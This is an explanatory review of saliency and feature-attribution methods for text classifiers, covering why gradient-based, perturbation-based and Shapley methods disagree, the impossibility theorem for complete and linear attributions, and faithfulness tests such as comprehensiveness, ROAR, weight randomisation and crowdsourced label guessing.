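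Embeddings make this difference larger. Suppose a classifier adds up the embeddings of a review's tokens and takes the dot product of the sum with a weight vector $w$. The gradient for every token is $w$, so the gradient norms are all equal and can't rank the tokens. Gradient × input gives each token its exact contribution, $w \cdot x_i$. A method that replaces a token with [MASK], whose embedding is $m$, rather than with the zero vector gives it a score of $w \cdot (x_i - m)$. This subtracts $w \cdot m$ from every score, which preserves the ranking but can change a score's sign.

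### Either word or both words

The capped term $\min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$ equals 1 if the review contains either word. The product $x_1 x_2$ equals 1 only if it contains both. When both words are present, the methods score them as follows:

| Method | Either word suffices | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
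| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Surrogate, all versions weighted equally | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Deleting "awful" changes nothing in the first case and removes the whole effect in the second, but a developer can't tell from a score of 0.5 which will happen. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry, two of the axioms behind integrated gradients, must give each word half in both cases, because the output rises by 1 and the two words are interchangeable.

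Leave-one-out separates these two cases but confuses others. It also gives (0, 0) to two words the classifier ignores, and (1, 1) to two words that each add 1 independently. Using it with integrated gradients resolves these examples. A share of 0.5 with a deletion effect of 0 points to redundancy, and the same share with a deletion effect of 1 means the words work only together.

A direct measure of the interaction takes four runs of the classifier:

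$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is −1 when either word suffices, +1 when both are needed, and 0 when each word has its own separate effect.

LIME falls between the two groups. For inputs of 0 or 1, $x_1 x_2 = x_1 + x_2 - \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$. Because LIME satisfies linearity and gives "awful" a score of 1 for the function $x_1$ alone, the word's score in the product must be 1 minus its score in the capped term. In the 30-word version of the review, "awful" scores 0.36 in the capped term and 0.64 in the product at the default width, and 0.501 and 0.499 at unlimited width. The default width preserves some of the distinction because it gives more weight to copies with few deletions. But a word that independently adds 0.36 to the logit also scores 0.36, so a reader can't identify an overlap from the score alone.

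*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives an example from fact-checking. The name "Rodney" occurs in both a claim and the evidence for it, and the match between the two occurrences supports the verdict. One score per token can't represent that match. The thesis describes explanations that score pairs of tokens or longer spans instead. A long text has far more pairs than tokens, so these explanations need a way to select what to show.

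The scores may also fail to reflect word order. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 whenever a text contains both "not" and "good", and another does so only when "not" comes directly before "good". For the text "not good", both give the same output for the full text and every shortened copy, so any method that only deletes words gives them identical scores. Finding the difference requires a text that arranges the words differently, such as "good, not dull", for which the first classifier outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

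### The same fit in different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring eight methods under one description. Each method approximates the classifier $f$ by a linear model $g$ on altered versions of the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\ \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration and $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on the altered input. The weights of the best $g$ are the importance scores. The methods differ in the alterations they use, which define a neighbourhood of the input, and in whether $g$ must match the classifier's outputs or its gradients.

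| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise added, with its size shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Whole input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Leave-one-out | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |
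| LIME | Random sets of features removed, weighted by closeness to the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The eighth method is a variant of LIME that adds random noise instead of removing features.

For SmoothGrad, the linear model is fitted to the gradients of $f$ at noisy copies of the input. A linear model has one constant vector of slopes, $w$, so the fit minimises the average of $\|\nabla f(x + \xi) - w\|^2$ over $w$. The mean of a set of vectors has the smallest average squared distance from them, so the best $w$ is the mean of the noisy gradients, which is the SmoothGrad score. For integrated gradients, the slopes are taken with respect to a multiplier on each input, which gives $x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$. The mean of these slopes along the line from zero to $x$ is the integrated gradients score.

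The best linear fit in a neighbourhood can still be poor. Halfway from the empty review to "awful terrible slow", the classifier's logit is 1.15, but the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) predict 0.65. Because the weights match the average slopes along the path, the prediction is right at both ends but can be wrong in between.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. They consider the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs, and show that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large. This follows because every linear model has some input where its error reaches that size, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains it.

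Any weighted sum with an intercept is off by at least 0.25 on some version of the made-up review, because it has to spread an interaction of −1 over the four combinations of keeping or deleting "awful" and "terrible". The leave-one-out scores correctly predict a logit of 1.3 when "awful" is deleted, but they also predict 1.3 when both strong words are deleted and the logit is actually 0.3. The scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) are correct for the double deletion but not for the single one. The theorem doesn't apply to a linear classifier, whose smallest worst-case error is zero. It also doesn't show that a developer would care about the neighbourhood where an explanation fails.

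Han and colleagues showed the effect on trained networks, though with tabular data instead of text. They took a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, scored the features in 100 test cases, altered those with the lowest scores, and measured how much the prediction changed. The ranking of the methods depended on the alteration. LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the researchers set the features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise.

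To choose among methods, they propose that an explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad meet this criterion, but methods that return weight times input do not. The criterion is questionable for text. In the classifier that adds up embeddings, returning the weights gives every token the same vector, whereas weight times input shows what each word contributed.

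Their other advice for discrete data is easier to accept. Random noise makes no sense for words, and removing words tests only two of the many values a position in a text can have. They conclude that none of the eight methods suits discrete inputs in general and suggest designing new ones. For text, such a method might replace each word with many different words.

### Measured disagreement on text

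In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared rankings on two classifiers, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions). They explained 500 texts from each of five data sets, two with film reviews and three with pairs of sentences.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The mean τ, excluding attention weights and pairs of methods with a common implementation, was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Assuming no ties, the methods ordered about 71% of token pairs the same way on the BiLSTM and 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance.

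*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) reports the results in more detail. These are the figures for the film reviews:

| Methods compared | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

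DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a baseline input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, Grad-SHAP using integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP using DeepLIFT.

Low values of τ can exaggerate the disagreement, because the measure counts every pair of tokens equally. Suppose two methods agree completely on the two tokens that matter in a 20-token text and order the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs, 37 include at least one important token, so the expected τ is 37/190, or 0.19. In a 100-token text, it would be 0.04. Neely and colleagues show a film-review sentence for which the average τ is 0.01, although almost all the methods highlight the word "technically".

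*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends comparing scores with Pearson's correlation instead of comparing rankings, because tiny differences can reorder tokens whose scores are all close to zero. But Neely and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations and got similar results, so the choice of measure doesn't explain all of the disagreement. It also doesn't easily explain why the methods agreed so much more on the BiLSTM than on DistilBERT for the same reviews. DistilBERT has more layers and uses layer normalisation, but the experiments didn't isolate a cause.

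Comparing only the top tokens requires choosing how many to compare. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares explanations of an LSTM that classifies news sentences by topic, using the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. It measures feature agreement, the share of these words that two methods have in common, and rank agreement, the share that also have the same rank in both.

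Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient × input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random rankings of a sentence of average length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 by chance. Krishna and colleagues treat such values as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, but rank agreement is a very strict measure. If one method puts an extra word first and otherwise keeps the other's order, every later word moves down one position, and rank agreement is 0 even though 10 of the top 11 words are the same.

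Their results only partly fit the account by Han and colleagues. On tabular data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other, as expected from their neighbourhoods. On the news sentences, the gradient-based methods correlated fairly well with one another and less well with LIME and KernelSHAP. Agreement on text therefore depends on more than the neighbourhood. Gradient-based methods also have to reduce an embedding's many slopes to one number, and methods that remove words have to choose what to replace them with.

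In a 20-token text, two random rankings share on average a quarter of their top 5 tokens and three quarters of their top 15. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) therefore chooses the number of tokens separately for each explanation by looking for scores that stand out. This reduced the disagreement, particularly for integrated gradients and gradient × input. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) refines this procedure by treating a run of neighbouring high scores as one signal. It found that methods that pick different words often pick them from the same phrase, so part of the disagreement is about which word in a phrase scores highest.

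On news summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that LIME and attention ordered 54% of pairs the same way, close to the 50% expected by chance, while attention and DeepLIFT agreed on 75%. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, compared six methods on BERT and the newer ModernBERT. They measured how often each method's top-ranked token fell in each position or belonged to each type, rather than correlating the methods' rankings of the same text. The methods had different systematic biases even when the labels were random and the classifiers had nothing to learn.

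### Whether disagreement proves an error

A difference between two rankings doesn't by itself show that at least one of them is wrong. The difference must first concern tokens that matter, and a low τ over a whole text doesn't establish that, as the example with "technically" shows. A developer needs to see different tokens at the top of the rankings, by a margin larger than the variation between repeated runs.

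The argument also assumes that both methods estimate the same quantity. In the made-up review, the gradient ranks "slow" first and integrated gradients ranks it last. Both calculations are correct because the two methods measure different quantities.

This assumes that there is one ideal ranking for each prediction. Neely and colleagues doubt that, because a ranking describes only a narrow part of a model's behaviour and several rankings may be equally faithful. They therefore reject judging a new method by its agreement with established ones. Sarpong and Commey go further and call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed", since it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

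When two methods have the same target, disagreement between them means that at least one is in error. For one output, one baseline and one definition of absence, the Shapley values are fixed numbers. If Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP used the same settings and had a τ of 0.04, at least one of them estimated those numbers badly. The same reasoning applies when two runs of LIME with different random seeds disagree, or when integrated gradients gives different results with 5 and 300 steps. The remedy is more computation or a better approximation.

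Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are correct. Three methods in the table give (0, 0, 0.3), and all three miss the joint contribution of the strong words. Kamp and colleagues found, on both artificial and natural text, that the method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased towards particular positions or tokens. This gives some reason to distrust an outlier, but a majority of methods can share the same flaw.

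Practitioners have no established way to settle these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered conflicting explanations. In a separate survey, 86% of responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do.

### The impossibility theorem

Even if each method answers its own question correctly, good mathematical properties aren't enough to justify choosing one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two such properties don't allow a developer to infer how a model behaves when an input changes.

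In their setting, a developer sees only the scores for one input and wants to know how the output responds as one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. There are two candidate behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The developer may use any rule that decides between them from the scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first candidate when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models in a given class. The theorem is

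$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss that ignores the scores already achieves a sum of exactly 1.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. Plain gradients, leave-one-out and LIME are not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

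The feature must also be able to take values outside the interval of width $2\delta$, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside it. The class of models must include functions that follow either candidate behaviour inside the interval and are simple piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A model with one feature shows the idea of the proof. Let the feature be 1, the baseline 0 and the interval 0.9 to 1.1. By completeness, the score is $f(1) - f(0)$. Across the interval, model A's output rises from 0.9 to 1.1, model B's falls from 1.1 to 0.9, and both equal 1 at the input. Below the interval, the models can behave in any way, so let both output 0.5 at the baseline. Both then have a score of 0.5, although a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. Linearity extends this to many features, because the class includes models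 that depend on only one of them.

The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from the scores of a complete and linear method. Integrated gradients satisfies both requirements without contradiction, and the theorem doesn't compare one method with another. It therefore doesn't support Sarpong and Commey's summary, which is that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

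Some inference from scores is still possible. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient perfectly separates models whose output barely responds to small enough changes in a feature from models whose output clearly does. Complete and linear methods fail at this task because their scores also depend on how the model behaves near a distant baseline. The gradient gives no guarantee about larger changes.

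The theorem fits text imperfectly because it assumes continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent has only two values. If a classifier depends on a single such word and the baseline is its absence, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of deleting the word, so the inference is perfect. With two words the inference can fail, as the examples of either word and both words show. A position that could hold any word in the vocabulary is closer to the theorem's setting. For example, the score of "awful" measured against [MASK] does not limit how much the classifier's output could change if "awful" were replaced with "dreadful".

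The main objection is that the theorem considers the worst case over a very large class of models. Training may never produce a network that curves like models A and B, and a score could still be informative about the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule this out, but they offer a partial answer for a much simpler class, $f(x) = a x^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the baseline, the score and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models.

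They also tested networks trained on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, with ten networks per data set and 20 inputs per network. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images. These results weaken the objection, but they don't settle whether it holds for text, because the image tests were about single pixels, which rarely matter, whereas a single word often does.

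*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) presents a theory in which an explanation of one prediction reveals nothing about a complex classifier unless one adds an assumption, for example that the classifier is simple or that its explanations are stable near the input. An objection that relies on the regularity of trained networks makes such an assumption and needs evidence for it that doesn't come from the scores.

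Running the model on changed inputs provides that evidence directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a feature matters, if the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$. To detect a change of at least $\epsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, $n$ random trials succeed with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm when the feature has no effect. With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials detect the effect of a single feature with a probability of 92%. For ten features that may act together, the number rises to about 20,000, so this approach works best when a developer already suspects a particular feature. For a text classifier, the equivalent is to delete or replace the suspected words in several ways and compare the outputs.

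## Testing scores by deleting tokens and by asking people

Changing a few words and running the classifier again shows whether those words mattered in one text. To judge a saliency method, researchers do the same across whole test sets, deleting the tokens that the method ranks highest and measuring how far the classifier's output falls. They also ask people to judge the top-ranked words. Researchers use both kinds of test because correct saliency scores are rarely available for comparison.

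### Why there is no answer key

Nobody can supply the correct importance scores for a classifier's prediction the way people can supply the correct label for a review. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations wouldn't need them. They also reject grading explanations against the words that people consider good evidence, because those words show what a model should use rather than what it does use. A classifier that mislabels a review, or labels it correctly by reading only "7 out of 10", also needs an explanation, and it may have used words that people wouldn't mark.

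An answer key exists only in special cases, such as the made-up review or data in which researchers have planted a shortcut. For ordinary classifiers, they test for properties that they expect faithful scores to have. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind these tests and leave open whether they are true:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so they should receive the same scores. Integrated gradients fails this test on $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$, which agree on every actual review but receive different scores.
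- Similar texts with similar predictions should receive similar scores.
- Some tokens matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting highly ranked tokens should then change the prediction, and deleting low-ranked ones should not.

Deletion tests rest on the assumption of independence, which "awful" and "terrible" violate.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets, proposed the two deletion measures that most later work uses. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text, and let $r$ be the top-ranked tokens. Then

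$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain, so a low value is good, despite the name. Either value can be negative if the classifier becomes more confident in that class on the shortened text.

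In the made-up review, the gradient ranks "slow" first and integrated gradients ranks it last. Both methods give "awful" and "terrible" equal scores, and the table puts "awful" ahead in each tie.

| Ranking | Top tokens | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slow | 0.055 | 0.211 |
| Integrated gradients | awful | 0 | 0.055 |
| Gradient | slow, awful | 0.055 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | awful, terrible | 0.211 | 0.055 |

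With one top token, the gradient has better comprehensiveness and integrated gradients has better sufficiency. With two, both results reverse, though the classifier and the saliency scores are unchanged. Deleting "awful" has no effect while "terrible" remains, so the first choice of integrated gradients adds nothing to its comprehensiveness until its second choice is deleted too.

DeYoung and colleagues set the number of tokens to the average length of the evidence that people marked in each data set. They also averaged over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%, and called this average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. On film reviews, using a classifier that combined BERT with an LSTM, the averages were:

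| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME had the best values of both measures on six of the seven data sets. Integrated gradients was not part of the comparison.

### Deleted words make unfamiliar texts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that altered texts, like LIME's shortened copies, differ from anything in the classifier's training data. Suppose a method ranks "the", "of" and "is" highest. Deleting them could change the classifier's prediction because the resulting text is unusual, even if these words have no effect in ordinary sentences, and the method would get credit for the change. Sufficiency is more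 prone to this problem than comprehensiveness, because a few isolated words resemble a normal review even less than a review with a few words missing does.

Deleting tokens at random gives a rough idea of how much damage deletion does by itself. On the film reviews, it lowered the probability by 0.058 on average, compared with 0.187 for LIME, so the general strangeness of texts with missing tokens doesn't explain LIME's result. But deletions chosen by a method may make a text strange in a different way from random ones. Hase and colleagues argue for tests that use altered texts from within the training distribution.

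Remove and retrain (ROAR) began as a test for image classifiers. For text, it masks the top-ranked tokens in the training and test data, trains a new classifier on the masked training texts and measures its accuracy on the masked test texts. Retraining makes masked texts familiar to the classifier. If the scores identify important tokens, accuracy should fall further than it does after masking the same number of random tokens.

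Redundant words can also make a correct ranking look wrong. If the masks cover every "awful", the retrained classifier can learn to rely on "terrible" instead, and accuracy hardly falls. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore compute new scores from each retrained classifier before masking more tokens, a procedure called Recursive ROAR. They tested four kinds of importance score on eight data sets and two kinds of classifier, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and LSTMs with attention. How faithful a method was depended on both the classifier and the task, and they found no method that was faithful in every case.

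A more basic drawback of retraining is that it tests a different model. Suppose a classifier uses only the numeric rating in each review, and a saliency method correctly ranks the rating first. After the ratings are masked, the new classifier learns to use the adjectives and does almost as well. The small loss of accuracy shows only that the data contain other evidence for the label, which the original classifier didn't use.

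*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the second model by including masked texts in the classifier's original training. The test masks the most important tokens in steps, for example a tenth at a time, and recomputes the scores after each step. It also checks statistically that each masked text still resembles the training data. This deals with both objections, but only for classifiers trained this way.

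### Methods that delete words themselves

Deletion tests may also favour methods that work by deletion. When only the top token is deleted, comprehensiveness equals that token's leave-one-out score for the probability, so no method can beat leave-one-out on this measure, whatever the classifier does internally. A search over many deletion orders can also find a ranking with nearly the highest possible AOPC. If AOPC defined faithfulness, that ranking would be the best explanation.

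Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) note in *Normalized AOPC* that one existing criticism of deletion measures is that they are a kind of saliency method, so testing another method against them may show only how similar the two are. This could explain LIME's lead in the ERASER results, since LIME fits its scores to the classifier's outputs on texts with missing words.

Methods that work by removing words don't always do best on deletion tests. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting from the top of each ranking, and measured how fast the classifier's performance fell. Gradient-based scores did better than LIME, sampled Shapley values and leave-one-out, which all work by removing words. Leave-one-out may have been hurt because it replaced the missing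 word with a zero vector while the test used a mask token, and because it measures the effect of removing one token while the test removes many together.

### Six methods on three kinds of classifier

Masking was one of five tests in that study. Two others measured how well the scores agree with human highlights and how well they predict the classifier's confidence. The remaining two checked whether similar internal activity comes with similar scores, both when different classifiers process the same text and when one classifier processes different texts. Atanasova and colleagues ran the tests on a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT, using three data sets: pairs of sentences where one may contradict the other, film reviews, and tweets labelled by sentiment. They did not test integrated gradients.

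These are the averages over the five tests for BERT, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
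| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Over all nine combinations of classifier and data set, a gradient-based method had the highest average seven times and LIME twice.

The study tested two versions of gradient × input, which both multiply each slope by the matching number in the embedding. One takes the mean of these products. This is the dot product divided by a constant, so it ranks tokens exactly as the usual definition of gradient × input does, and it was among the weakest methods. The other takes the L2 norm of the products, which discards their signs so they can't cancel, and it was among the strongest. A developer who reads that "gradient × input" did well in this study should check which version their software computes.

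The averages are a poor measure of faithfulness alone, because one of the five tests measures plausibility. On film reviews, even random scores reached 0.517, above three of the methods in the table. The separate masking results are better evidence of faithfulness, and they also favour gradients with an L2 norm.

### Comparing one classifier with another

A deletion score depends on the classifier as well as on the ranking. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that both output 1 for a text with four features. In one, the features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Deleting them in that order produces total drops in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. In the other, they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average drop is 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the model that relies more on one feature gets the higher comprehensiveness score.

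The best score any ranking can reach also depends on how words interact. It is lower when either of two words is enough to produce the output than when the classifier needs both.

On short business reviews, the highest average drop that any deletion order could achieve was about 0.3 for one classifier and about 0.8 for another. An average drop of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first classifier and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the limits for that text and classifier:

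$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

In the made-up review, the average drop in probability over one, two and three deletions ranges from 0.114 to 0.166, depending on the order in which tokens are deleted. The integrated gradients order gives the largest average drop, so its normalised comprehensiveness is 1. The gradient order gives an average drop of 0.132, which normalises to 0.35.

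Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is impossible for long texts, so the method uses a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders. With BERT, the search took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512.

Edin and colleagues tested the correction on twelve classifiers, five data sets and eight saliency methods. It sometimes changed the ranking of classifiers a great deal, with Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after as low as 0.25. It hardly changed the ranking of methods for a given classifier, where τ was between 0.81 and 0.99. Unnormalised scores can therefore be used to choose a method for one classifier, but not to claim that one classifier is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared classifiers without normalising.

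### Randomising the weights

Another test changes the classifier and leaves the text alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reason that a network's weights contain everything it learned, so a method useful for finding faults must give different scores when the weights change. They replace the trained weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compare the scores before and after. For example, the gradient of the linear function $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give new scores. They also train a network on shuffled labels and compare its scores with those of one trained on the correct labels.

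Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass so that only non-negative gradients get through each ReLU. Its maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, on images, every method that leaves the backward pass unaltered responded to random weights, though the outcome depended on how the experimenters drew the random weights.

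*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the original verdict and shows that the outcome depends on the data. When an image contains a single object, saliency maps for trained and untrained networks may both highlight it because nothing else is there. The paper uses images containing two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the check.

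Atanasova and colleagues compared saliency scores from trained text classifiers with scores from untrained ones that had random weights. Gradient-based scores that were averaged into one number per token agreed with human highlights about as poorly as the scores from untrained classifiers, and sometimes more poorly. Using the L2 norm instead of the mean gave much better agreement. Guided backpropagation with an L2 norm did nearly as well as the plain gradient on their CNN, so its failure on images is weak evidence of how it behaves on a shallow text classifier.

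Passing the check shows little about a method. Even a formula that turned the weights into arbitrary numbers would pass, because its output would change when the weights did. The check can detect a method that ignores the classifier, but it can't rank methods that use it.

### Agreement with human highlights

The ERASER data sets come with words or sentences that people marked as evidence for the label. DeYoung and colleagues score each method's ranking of the words by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is higher when the marked words are nearer the top. On film reviews, attention reached 0.417, the gradient 0.385, LIME 0.280 and random scoring 0.259. By comprehensiveness, however, LIME ranked first of the three methods and attention last.

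The two tests can conflict because agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, while comprehensiveness is meant to measure faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues say that agreement with human highlights doesn't establish what the model relied on.

The highlights are also an imperfect record of the evidence. The original annotators of the film reviews marked enough text to justify the label but not all the relevant text, so a method could lose points for ranking a good but unmarked phrase highly. DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for part of the data. Their annotators agreed well but not completely, with a Cohen's κ of 0.71 on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

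### Guessing the label from the top words

In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers label texts instead of asking for their opinion of the explanations. The workers saw only the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words of a text, in their original positions, with dots in place of the rest, and could answer "I don't know". Five workers judged each version of 100 film reviews and 100 news items, all of which BERT had classified correctly.

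The scores below average the percentage of texts for which the workers' most common answer was right, with extra weight on the versions that showed fewer words:

| Method | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Gradient | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Gradient × input | 52.1 | 71.5 |
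| Random | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 |

Integrated gradients came first on both data sets. Gradient × input, DeepLIFT and LIME were not significantly better than random on both.

Lu and colleagues compared their results with published results from other tests. Earlier work with BERT on film reviews had found LIME the best of six methods on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, whereas LIME ranked last in Lu and colleagues' test. For three methods on RoBERTa, the ranking from Recursive ROAR matched the workers' ranking, with integrated gradients first, the gradient second and gradient × input third.

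LIME's results may have reversed because the two tests evaluated different scores, as the deletion figures came from a different group's experiments. Lu and colleagues used the default settings of Captum, a software library whose version of LIME generates only a few dozen altered copies of each text, compared with 5,000 in the original library. For texts of up to 256 tokens, so few copies would leave the scores mostly noise. Lu and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to distrust LIME at those settings, but a weaker reason to distrust it in general.

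Showing workers more words sometimes made them do worse. For one negative review, they answered correctly when shown the 5 or 10 words that integrated gradients ranked highest, which included "problem", but incorrectly when shown the top 20, 30 or 40. Such reversals occurred in 54 of the 100 film reviews with LIME and 28 with integrated gradients. A single word can change how a person reads all the others, so the workers' answers don't depend only on whether they can see the important words.

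Lu and colleagues think people should ultimately decide how interpretable a method is, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. If a classifier had learned to associate "eastwood" with positive reviews, a faithful method would rank that name near the top, but workers who saw it would learn little about the label. The method would then score poorly on the crowdsourcing test, even though it had revealed what a developer needs to know. The test suits someone who wants a few words that convey a correct prediction. Separate experiments are needed to test whether scores help people find faults.

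A second round with 400 more workers used texts that BERT had misclassified. The workers recovered the true label much less often, but this is hard to interpret because a method could score low either by finding the misleading words or by finding nothing useful. Random words also scored low.

### Newer classifiers

Nearly all these rankings come from BERT, its close relatives and older networks. In their study of bias, Kamp and colleagues tested both BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor. On randomly labelled sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured certain positions in both models, and the bias was larger in ModernBERT. On sequences of 18 different punctuation marks, the bias was large in BERT and almost absent in ModernBERT. Switching to a newer classifier doesn't reliably remove a method's bias.

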